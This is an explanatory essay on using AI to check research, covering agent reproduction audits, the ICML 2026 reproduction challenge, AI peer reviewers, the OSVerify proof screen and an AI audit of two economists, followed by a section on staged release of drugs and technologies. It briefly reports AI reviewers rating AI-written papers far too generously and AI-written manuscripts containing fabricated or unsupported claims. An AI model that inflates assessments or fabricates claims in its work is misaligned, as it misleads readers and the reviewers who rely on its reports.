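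Dong and colleagues also show why a failed rerun is weak evidence against a paper. They audited 133 tables and figures in 36 papers for a conference called STAI-X, and 85 of the checks failed. The agent classified 68 of those failures as needing no fix from the authors, for example because an experiment exceeded the agent's 30-minute limit or used private data. Three of the 48 successful checks still turned up something that needed clarification or repair. Authors had filled in a checklist saying what their code should reproduce, and this helped. When the team repeated the audit on ten of the papers with blank checklists, the agent flagged 72 per cent of results for action, compared with 58 per cent with completed checklists.

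### Reproducing a whole conference

In July 2026 Hugging Face (2026), a platform for sharing AI models, and the research site alphaXiv invited people to use coding agents to try to reproduce papers from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people published 6,816 logbooks of their attempts over 19 days, covering 2,226 papers, about a third of those ICML had accepted.

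| Result (a paper can appear in more than one row) | Share of the 2,226 papers |
|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 12% (266 papers) |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | 23% |
| Independent teams got conflicting results | 11% (242 papers) |

Under Hugging Face's rules, an automated judge gave each claim two points for a full reproduction or a full falsification, one point for a "toy" reproduction on a reduced scale, and none for anything else. A failed run did not count as a falsification. The scoring gave participants no reason to favor reproduction over falsification, but either earned them more points than admitting that a test was inconclusive.

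Some toy tests were very small. In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, a participant called JIghomena used ten maths problems and a small commercial model in place of the experiments in a paper about running language models on long texts. JIghomena expected to earn only toy-scale points, and such a test could hardly show whether the paper was right.

Conflicts were probably more common than 11 per cent suggests, because a paper could produce one only if at least two teams attempted it. Some papers may have had only one logbook, though the average was about three. Teams could also disagree without either making a mistake. Hugging Face's guide for the agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, let them replace an expensive model with a similar open one, so two careful teams could test the same claim on different models and get different answers.

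The exercise found real errors. Scott's *AI Can Create Faster Than You Can Review* describes a paper with a mistake in its proof. One of that paper's reviewers had written, "I did not check all the proofs carefully". But some of the supposed falsifications were wrong. Salunkhe and colleagues report that the organisers rechecked every falsification, and Dong and colleagues mention one that the organisers withdrew because the agent had compared running times in different units.

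Other headline figures depend even more on the definition of failure. 程 reports that an American company audited ICML's 168 oral presentations and found that 58 of the 92 papers with enough checkable claims "could not be reproduced". The company counted a paper as a failure if agents reproduced no more than 40 per cent of its claims. With a cut-off of 80 per cent, it would have counted 84 failures. Four papers relied on AI models that had since gone offline, so nobody can rerun those experiments, however sound they were.

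### Judging whether a result matters

AI reviewers tend to be too generous to AI-written papers. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI reviewers gave such papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while people gave the same papers 3.8. In another study, the share of AI-written papers that a judging model rated comparable to human work rose from 14 to 82 per cent when the researchers switched to a different model. In MLReplicate, a 2026 benchmark, automated review accepted ten of 45 AI-written manuscripts. Human reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59 per cent of their reviews of those ten.

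AI reviewers can also agree with people. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) report submitting an AI-written paper to an experimental conference. Two of the three AI reviewers gave it a 4, as did the human reviewer. The third gave it a 6, a strong accept, and saw "no significant weaknesses". All three AI reviewers rated their confidence at 5, while the human reviewer chose 3. One paper proves little, but an editor who weighted these reviews by confidence would have given the mistaken strong accept more weight than the human review.

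Judging which work is important is also the hardest job to test, because nobody has a set of correct answers to compare against. Human reviewers' scores did not predict which accepted NeurIPS papers would attract citations, so an AI system that imitated those scores perfectly would not necessarily recognise important work.

Using AI to help human reviewers seems more promising. In a randomised trial at ICLR in 2025, Thakkar and colleagues offered reviewers AI feedback on more than 20,000 reviews. The feedback pointed out vague comments, misunderstandings and rude remarks. About 27 per cent of the reviewers who got it revised their reviews, and people comparing the versions blind usually preferred the revised ones. Acceptance rates did not change significantly. The trial measured how clear and useful the reviews were, but not whether reviewers caught more errors.

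*ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026) reports a study of ICML's rules on reviewers' use of language models. Scores differed by only 0.002 points across 24,661 submissions. AI help may change scores very little, or reviewers may have ignored the rules.

### Letting AI reject but not approve

An expert who reads every AI-generated proof will spend most of their time on wrong ones. Nie and colleagues propose one-sided verification, in which AI can reject a candidate but only a person can approve it. The user sets a limit, say 5 per cent, on the share of valid candidates the AI may reject. Within that limit, the AI rejects as many invalid ones as it can, and experts review the rest.

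Their program, OSVerify, divides a proof into parts and prompts a model to propose specific errors in each part and in the whole. A model then evaluates each proposed error separately many times, voting each time on whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. The program rejects the proof if any single error gets enough votes.

This works because judging a proposed error is easier than finding one, which fits Toda's experience in economics. The same model scored 0.68 at telling sound proofs from flawed ones and 0.90 at telling whether a proposed error was real, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

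Nie and colleagues tested the program on three sets of mathematical problems with known solutions. They used fairly weak models, to imitate research that is too hard for the AI to solve reliably, and gave them neither the solutions nor a proof assistant. For comparison, they had the same model judge each whole proof 16 times and counted the votes. With a limit of 5 per cent, voting rejected 36 per cent of the invalid research-level proofs, and OSVerify rejected 58 per cent. Across the three sets, OSVerify left experts an average of 46 per cent fewer invalid proofs than voting did. Extra training for the model that judges the errors raised that reduction to 57 per cent.

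The number of proofs an expert has to read for each valid one that gets through is:

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *m*))

Here *p* is the share of proofs that are valid, *r* is the share of invalid proofs that the AI rejects, and *m* is the share of valid proofs that it rejects. If one proof in 100 is valid, an expert with no AI screen reads 100 proofs for each valid one. On the research-level figures, voting reduces this to 68 and OSVerify to 45. If one in ten is valid, the expert reads ten proofs with no screen, seven with voting and five with OSVerify.

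The real savings could be smaller. Nie and colleagues calculated them from the number of proofs left to read, without timing any experts. The wrong proofs that survive are probably the most convincing ones, which take longest to refute. The team also chose the voting cut-off and measured the results on the same proofs, so the program might do somewhat worse on new ones. And if the AI rejects a valid proof, no one will notice unless people audit a random sample of the rejects.

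### When checkers miss the same flaws

A second checker helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If two checkers each miss a share *q* of flaws, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the share that both miss is:

*q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*)

Suppose each checker misses 20 per cent of errors. If their misses are independent, *ρ* is zero and they jointly miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, so the second checker catches four fifths of what the first one missed. If *ρ* is 0.5, they jointly miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12 per cent, and the second checker catches only two fifths of what the first one missed.

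Adding more checkers of the same kind may hardly help. Checkers would have a correlation of 0.5 if they succeeded or failed together on a random half of the flaws and independently on the rest. A third checker would then reduce the joint misses only from 12 to 10.4 per cent, and no number of checkers could bring them below 10. Similarly, when Nie and colleagues asked one model for more and more votes on whole proofs, the share of invalid proofs it rejected rose at first and then levelled off.

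A less accurate checker can therefore be the better one to add if it makes different mistakes. If a person misses 40 per cent of flaws, independently of the AI, together they would miss 8 per cent. Adding a second AI that misses only 20 per cent, but whose errors are correlated with the first's, would leave 12 per cent undetected. In practice people and AI also tend to miss some of the same flaws, such as those that take rare expertise to see.

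A different review method can help even if the models are similar. OSVerify found a mistake in an early version of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. People had missed the mistake, and so had 12 rounds of review with leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This is a single case, and a thirteenth ordinary review might have found the mistake too.

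Extra checkers also raise more false alarms. If two independent checkers each wrongly reject 5 per cent of good papers, and either can veto a paper, nearly 10 per cent of good papers will be rejected. People can game automated reviewers by making changes that raise a paper's score without improving the research.

### The audit of Saez and Zucman

Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman are economists at the University of California, Berkeley, who study inequality and taxing the rich. In October 2026 an anonymous website, *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, published an AI audit of 138 of their papers, many with other co-authors. It listed 2,035 problems, including 147 that it rated serious enough to change a headline number. Of the papers, 69 per cent had at least one of these serious problems. Of the major and moderate errors with a clear direction, 97 per cent made the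 paper's claim look stronger than it should.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each audited every paper without seeing the other's work, and recalculated the main numbers from the authors' files. A third AI agent then tried to refute each problem they reported, discarded the ones it could refute, looked for others, and graded the problems that remained. Using models from two companies may have made their errors less correlated, but nobody has published figures showing by how much.

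Cowen (2026), in a blog post with the same title, publicised the audit on 28 October, days before the American midterm elections. Zucman replied the next day that researchers had examined the work for years and that its code and data were public. He called Cowen's promotion of the audit a hit job. Kelkar (2026), in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI*, points out that the auditor had shared neither code nor data. The audit was possible because the two economists had shared theirs, but nobody could check the audit itself in the same way.

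The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., whom Kelkar quotes, welcomes the prospect of AI making replication much cheaper. But he says replications "must also be replicable", and that the audit's failure to meet this standard is reason enough to ignore it. He is right to ignore the totals. About 340 of the 2,035 problems would be mistaken at the GPT-5 checker's false-alarm rate of 17 per cent, compared with about 35 at the 1.7 per cent that Iversen and colleagues found. Readers can't tell which rate is closer to the audit's without the auditor's records.

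The 97 per cent figure is also hard to interpret because the audit covers only papers by Saez and Zucman. Researchers in general may choose methods that favour their conclusions, and auditors who look for reasons to doubt a claim will mostly find reasons to weaken it. Auditing papers by economists who reach the opposite conclusions, using the same instructions, would help to distinguish these explanations from a bias specific to Saez and Zucman.

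Some individual criticisms deserve an answer anyway, because readers can check them without the auditor's help. For example, readers can compare a paper on a British wealth tax with the study it cites to check the site's claim that the paper assumes the rich already pay less tax than the study reports. According to the site, using the study's figures would reduce the estimated revenue from £10 billion to £8 billion.

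Kelkar is more pessimistic than Pielke about where this leads. He thinks AI checks could help science when authors and checkers cooperate, but that adversarial checks will produce an endless stream of papers and replications. At STAI-X, authors answered every issue and reviewers eventually closed all 20, while the audit of Saez and Zucman led to a public quarrel. However, a system that depends on authors' cooperation would be poor at catching fraud, so some adversarial checks are necessary, and publishing the evidence matters most for those.

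### When AI could replace a human check

Before an AI check replaces a human one, somebody should measure how often each misses flaws and raises false alarms on the same kind of work. One way is to plant known flaws in sound papers. If the AI finds all 60 of 60 planted flaws, then by the rule of three it probably misses fewer than 5 per cent of similar flaws. Planted flaws are the kind people think of, so experts should also fully check a random sample of the papers the AI passes.

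Rerunning code comes closest to meeting this standard. Reviewers seldom do it, so the alternative to an imperfect agent is usually no check at all. A person should still examine every failure the agent reports, because failed runs often have innocent causes.

AI could do much of the searching for errors while people judge what it finds. If the GPT-5 checker had read all 19,525 submissions to ICLR in 2026, it would have flagged about 92,000 possible errors. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken the conference's 18,054 reviewers about 50 minutes apiece. But a clean report from the AI would not justify skipping human review. If a fifth of papers have a serious flaw and the AI misses 40 per cent of those papers, about 9 per cent of the papers it passes will have a serious flaw, even if it raises no false alarms. That rate may be acceptable for deciding which papers to read first, but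 not for choosing a drug dose.

There is no comparable case for letting AI alone decide which results matter. Its judgments vary too much from model to model, and if a field relied on one model, that model's preferences would strongly influence what people study.

People also have to answer for an AI system's mistakes, since it has no career to lose. At STAI-X, people approved every issue before it reached the authors and decided when to close it. Because there were only 20 issues, the people approving them could look at the evidence for each, which made them responsible in practice as well as on paper. Someone who had to approve 1,000 flags a day could do little more than sign off on them.

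People should therefore be responsible for the decisions they make. A journal that replaces a reviewer with software chooses the software and decides how much time its staff have to check it, so the journal should be responsible for what the software misses. Similarly, the FAA could not blame Boeing's employees for every failure of the checks it had delegated to them. A company that sells a checker should be responsible for the error rates it advertises. Anyone who publishes an AI system's accusations should sign them and release what others need to test them. Authors also need a named person who can overturn a wrong verdict, as they had when ICLR's software flagged real references as fabricated.

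## Releasing in stages while testing continues

All the checks described so far can take place before release, but the first people who use a product can provide more evidence. Staged deployment means releasing a product to growing numbers of users, with each step depending on the results of the last. It needs a limited first group, a way to measure what happens to that group, a rule set in advance for when to widen or stop the release, and the power to withdraw the product.

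Software companies routinely release updates in stages. They send an update to perhaps 1 per cent of users first and continue only if the crash rate stays low. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike, which didn't stage one kind of update, sent a faulty file to its customers all at once. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but about 8.5 million Windows computers had already crashed, and people had to repair many of them by hand.

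Staged deployment lets a small first group use a product on weaker evidence, because few people are at risk, while general release can still require as much evidence as before. A regulator that lowers the standard instead lets anyone buy the product on the weaker evidence. If nobody measures what happens to the first users in a staged release, they take the risk and nobody learns from it.

### What a first stage can reveal

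Suppose a product seriously harms one user in 1,000. Releasing it to a million people would harm about 1,000 of them. A first stage of 10,000 people would harm about ten, and the chance that it would harm nobody is about one in 22,000. If the maker notices the problem and stops there, about 990 people are spared that harm.

Injuries can be hard to notice. If doctors report only one in ten, the maker should expect a single report and has a 37 per cent chance of getting none. The injury may also resemble a common illness. If it is a heart attack, and one user in 100 would have had one during the first stage anyway, there will be about 110 heart attacks instead of 100, and such a count often varies by ten through chance alone. By the formula used earlier for trials, reliably detecting that difference would take about 163,000 users and as many similar people who did not use the product. The FDA's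 Sentinel system searches insurance claims and medical records partly to make comparisons of this size possible.

Unusual injuries are much easier to notice. In April 2021 American officials paused Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after six reports of a rare kind of blood clot among about 6.8 million doses. The main trial had given the vaccine to about 22,000 people, far too few to reveal a harm that rare. Doctors noticed it after release because the clots came with a low platelet count, an unusual combination.

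Now suppose the injury from the first product takes five years to appear. A three-month first stage would not reveal it, so the maker would release the product to a million people, and about 1,000 of them would later fall ill. Extending the first stage to five years would solve this, but 990,000 people would have to wait for a product that is probably good.

Expanding use more slowly is a compromise. If 100,000 people start using the product each year, the first injuries appear when about 500,000 have used it. Stopping the release then prevents about half of the injuries, even if everyone who has already used the product remains at risk.

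### Accelerated approval in the United States

Since 1992, the FDA has been able to release drugs before testing is finished, through a process called accelerated approval that it created in response to pressure from patients. The agency can approve a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients do benefit. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that important drugs have reached patients about three years sooner this way.

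Accelerated approval includes measurement of the drug's effects, and regulators can withdraw approval, but the drug isn't limited to a small group of patients at first. Doctors can prescribe it as freely as any other. Cancer drugs accounted for more than 80 per cent of these approvals between 2010 and 2020 (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025, *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*), so most of the evidence is about them.

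In 2024 Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff published a study of cancer drugs given accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. They counted each use of a drug separately and followed 46 uses for more than five years. OncLive reports that 43 per cent had shown a clinical benefit, meaning longer survival or better quality of life. According to Maestro Database's *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (2024), another 41 per cent had shown neither, and the rest had no results yet. Healio's *‘Substantial uncertainty’ about clinical value of most accelerated approval cancer drugs* (2024) reports that 63 per cent had won regular approval. At least nine uses therefore won regular approval without showing either benefit.

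| | Liu and colleagues | Tibau and colleagues | Naci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they counted | 46 uses approved in 2013–2017 | 166 uses approved in 1992–2022 | 178,708 patients on 90 uses approved in 2012–2020 |
| Regular approval | 63% | 61% | 80% |
| Withdrawn | 22% | 18% | 17% |
| Still undecided | 15% | 20% | 3% |
| Shown to help | 43% (longer or better life) | 33% of those with regular approval (longer life) | 45% (longer life) |

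Some of the other drugs may help too. In cancer trials, patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their tumours grow, which makes a survival benefit harder to detect. But the FDA again relied on surrogate endpoints for 29 of the 48 regular approvals in Liu's study. A second trial that measures tumours can't show whether shrinking them helps patients live longer.

Naci and colleagues estimated that early access gave patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, about 76,000 more years of life in total, or an average of five months each. Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, accounted for 68 per cent of the gain. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, an average of about $263,000 per year of life gained overall and $4.5 million per year gained for breast cancer.

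The estimate counts only whether patients are alive or dead, not side effects or quality of life. It also treats the dates of regular approval as fixed, although some trials might have finished sooner if patients could have gotten the drug only by enrolling. Still, a few excellent drugs seem to have justified much of the risk, which makes it especially important to remove the failures quickly.

The FDA has often been slow to withdraw accelerated approvals. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years for drugs approved between 2013 and 2017. Part of that fall may not be real, because a drug approved in 2017 had not been on sale long enough to be withdrawn after ten years. Over the same period, the time to regular approval rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years.

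A long wait for results is itself a bad sign. In Tibau's data, 34 of the 102 uses that received regular approval had shown a survival benefit, and three quarters of those received approval within 3.4 years. Half of the other 68 took longer than 3.7 years. So at most about one in five of the uses still waiting after 3.7 years would go on to show a survival benefit, compared with one in three at the start.

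### The long withdrawal of Makena

Makena was an injection meant to prevent premature birth. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2011 because women who received it in one trial had fewer births before 37 weeks. In the confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women, 11.0 per cent of those on the drug gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 per cent of those on placebo, and babies in the drug group were no healthier.

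That result came out in 2019. FDA staff proposed withdrawing the drug in 2020, but the company fought the proposal and the agency did not end the approval until April 2023. By then, women had been able to get Makena for 12 years, including four after the trial failed.

Early use had also made the drug harder to test. American doctors already relied on the treatment, and few of their patients wanted to risk a placebo, so most of the women in the trial came from Russia and Ukraine. The company could then argue that the result did not apply to American women, who were at higher risk. Early use of bone marrow transplants for breast cancer had caused a similar problem in the 1990s.

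In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be "underway prior to approval, or within a specified time period" afterwards. Companies must report their progress twice a year, and Medical Xpress (2024) reports that the law streamlined withdrawals. Starting trials early should help. In Tibau's study, drugs whose trials were already running at accelerated approval received regular approval after a median of 2.8 years, compared with 5.6 years for the others. But the law does not limit who can take a drug in the meantime or require companies to measure survival.

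### Conditional and emergency permission

The European Union's version, called conditional marketing authorisation, expires after one year, and the company must apply to renew it while it collects the missing evidence. In principle, a drug without good results should leave the market unless somebody acts to keep it.

Regulators tend to renew conditional authorisations. The EU conditionally authorised Translarna, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne, in 2014. Later trials failed to confirm that it worked, and in September 2023 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) recommended against another renewal. After appeals and a request from the European Commission to look again, the authorisation ended in March 2025.

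European reviewers often face the same gaps in evidence as the FDA. *Assessment of Coverage in England of Cancer Drugs* examined 52 cancer drug uses with accelerated approval in the United States. When the EMA and NICE, the body that advises England's health service on what to buy, reviewed them, 43 had no data showing longer survival.

During a declared emergency, the FDA can authorise a product that might work, provided that its likely benefits outweigh its risks. In March 2020 it let hospitals use the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 on very little evidence. It revoked that permission in June, soon after the RECOVERY trial found that the drug did not reduce deaths. The FDA acted quickly partly because a large trial had been running while the permission was in force.

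The FDA was much stricter about COVID-19 vaccines, which healthy people would take. It asked for large trials that had followed at least half of the volunteers for two months after their last dose. Doses were scarce at first, so health workers and nursing home residents got them before most others, which happened to limit the first release. The companies soon offered the vaccine to volunteers who had received a placebo, which was fair to them but ended the comparison that could have revealed later effects.

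| Kind of permission | Limited first group | Evidence still to come | When permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| US accelerated approval | No | Confirmatory trial | When the FDA withdraws it |
| EU conditional authorisation | No | Studies that the EMA specifies | After a year, unless the EU renews it |
| US emergency use | Only if supplies are short or the FDA sets limits | Safety reports and, usually, continuing trials | When the FDA revokes it or the emergency declaration ends |

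### Treatments made for one patient

In February 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene editor designed to correct his specific mutation, which kept his liver from clearing ammonia properly. He improved enough to go home in June. An ordinary trial would have been impossible because few if any other patients shared the mutation.

A year later the FDA proposed a "plausible mechanism" framework for approving such treatments. AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026) explains that a company must identify a specific abnormality clearly linked to the disease and aim the treatment directly at the cause. According to AGG's *New Frontier*, supporting evidence can include signs that the treatment reached its target and comparisons with the usual course of the disease. McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook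 for individualized therapies* points out that the framework creates no new route to approval, though people often call it a pathway, and leaves the legal standard unchanged.

MichBio's *FDA Proposes a Path for Personalized Gene Editing* describes an October 2026 FDA proposal to let one licence cover several versions of a gene-editing treatment. A company would define in advance which components can vary, such as the guide RNA that directs the editor to a patient's mutation. It could then add a version within those limits as a manufacturing change, often without a new clinical trial. It would still have to test each combination of guide and editor for unintended edits, and the FDA would have to approve any widening of the limits.

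*Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026) and *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026) are still draft proposals, which the FDA labels "Not for implementation". Comments on the second were due by 27 November. The FDA also began a broader redesign of its reviews for rare diseases in October.

Treating patients one at a time could become a good form of staged deployment, because doctors can study each result before they treat the next patient. But by the rule of three, doctors would have to treat about 30 patients without a serious injury to show that the risk is probably below 10 per cent. They also can't undo a gene edit once they have made it.

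Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe support the framework for very rare mutations but worry that it will be used more widely. In Penn LDI's *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), they note that the FDA asks companies in its draft to explain why a randomised trial is infeasible. But FDA leaders had written that the approach would also be available for common diseases, and Tracy Beth Høeg, the head of the agency's drug centre, had said the agency would not limit it to ultra-rare ones.

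They are right to worry. When a child recovers from a single-gene disease that otherwise always gets worse, the treatment is the obvious explanation. Eczema often improves by itself, so improvement after treatment is weaker evidence that the drug worked, and there are enough patients to run a trial. A plausible mechanism isn't enough either, because most drugs that fail in phase II had one, and AI can propose many more with very little effort.

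### Why withdrawal gets harder

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

Medicines have this problem even though a regulator can legally withdraw them. In 2011 the FDA revoked its approval of Avastin for breast cancer because later trials had found serious side effects and no survival benefit. Women who believed the drug was keeping them alive pleaded with the agency to keep the approval, and some may have been right about their own cases. Medicare continued to pay for the treatment after the decision. Patients who would have done better without a drug usually can't tell, while those who lose access to it know what they have lost.

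Sellers also have a financial reason to delay. Suppose a drug earns $200 million a year under accelerated approval, and the company thinks its confirmatory trial has an even chance of failing. Sales would continue much as before if the trial succeeded but stop if it failed. Finishing the trial a year sooner would therefore cost the company an average of $100 million in sales.

Doctors learn to use the product and stop practising the alternative. Officials who withdraw it have to admit that they released something that didn't work. In engineering, other people build around a new part. An alloy that is easy to replace in a laboratory sample could take decades to replace in 500 bridges.

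### Keeping early release temporary

An expiry date makes the company show why a product should stay on sale. The date should fall soon after the trial is due to finish, and any extension should require a public reason, because renewals can easily become routine, as they did for Translarna. If the approval expires, patients who are doing well could continue treatment under a doctor's supervision. A withdrawn product can also return to the market. GSK began withdrawing its blood cancer drug Blenrep from the American market in 2022 after a confirmatory trial failed, and the FDA approved it again in 2025 after another trial succeeded.

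Compulsory data collection is most useful if it includes a comparison group. Researchers can count injuries from a register of users, but they can't easily tell how many would have happened anyway. Suppose 40 hospitals want a new device, and ten can start each quarter. If the hospitals start in random order, researchers can compare those that have the device with those still waiting, and every hospital gets it within a year. Aircraft makers could introduce a new alloy in stages by using it first in parts whose failure would not endanger the flight, then inspecting those parts as they age.

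Payment can remove the reward for delay. Axios' *Fast-tracked cancer drugs often fail to prove benefit* (2024) notes growing scrutiny of companies that charge high prices before their trials are complete. Let *R* be yearly sales at full price, *s* the share of that price that insurers pay before the result, and *q* the chance that the trial succeeds. Finishing a year sooner raises that year's income by (1 − *s*)*R* if the trial succeeds and lowers it by *sR* if it fails. The average change is:

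*q*(1 − *s*)*R* − (1 − *q*)*sR* = (*q* − *s*)*R*

The company therefore gains from speed only if *s* is smaller than *q*. In the example above, paying a quarter of the price would turn the $100 million loss into a $50 million gain.

If insurers pay too little, however, a company may abandon the drug. In 2022, Medicare decided to pay for Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug with accelerated approval, only for patients in clinical trials. Two years later, its maker dropped the drug and stopped the confirmatory trial, so patients never found out whether it worked. England's Cancer Drugs Fund reduces this risk by paying for promising drugs for a limited time while the health service collects evidence.

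Liability makes a company pay for injuries, and compulsory insurance can make it reveal its data, because an insurer will want to see the first stage's results before it covers a wider release. Both work best when an injury appears soon and somebody can trace it to the product. If the injury appears after 20 years, the company may no longer exist. The drug Makena had changed owners twice by the time the FDA withdrew it. A fund that sellers pay into before release would protect patients better, though small companies would find it harder to afford. Liability can also discourage companies from making useful products, which is why American law protected COVID-19 vaccine makers from most lawsuits.

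### Where a first stage cannot protect people

Releasing a product to a small group first does not limit its reach if the product spreads by itself. In 1935 scientists released about 2,400 cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads failed to control the beetles, and Australia now has perhaps 200 million of them. A gene drive, a genetic change designed to pass to nearly all of an animal's offspring, could spread from a trial in one village to a whole continent. Researchers can test gene drives in cages first, or design versions that die out after several generations. A published method for altering viruses also spreads without anyone deciding to release it further, and nobody can recall it.

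Staging also fails when the harm falls on outsiders whom nobody is measuring. Companies began selling CFCs in the 1930s as refrigerants that did not burn or poison people. A first stage in 10,000 kitchens would have shown that they worked well. CFCs damaged the ozone layer, but the damage depended on the total amount in the air, so a small release would have caused too little to notice.

Countries agreed to limit CFCs in 1987, but the gases last so long that scientists do not expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover until about 2066. Evidence about products that last this long has to come before release. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland recognised the danger in 1974, years before anyone discovered the ozone hole, by calculating what would happen to the gases high in the atmosphere. A company today can do that calculation for a new long-lasting gas before selling it.
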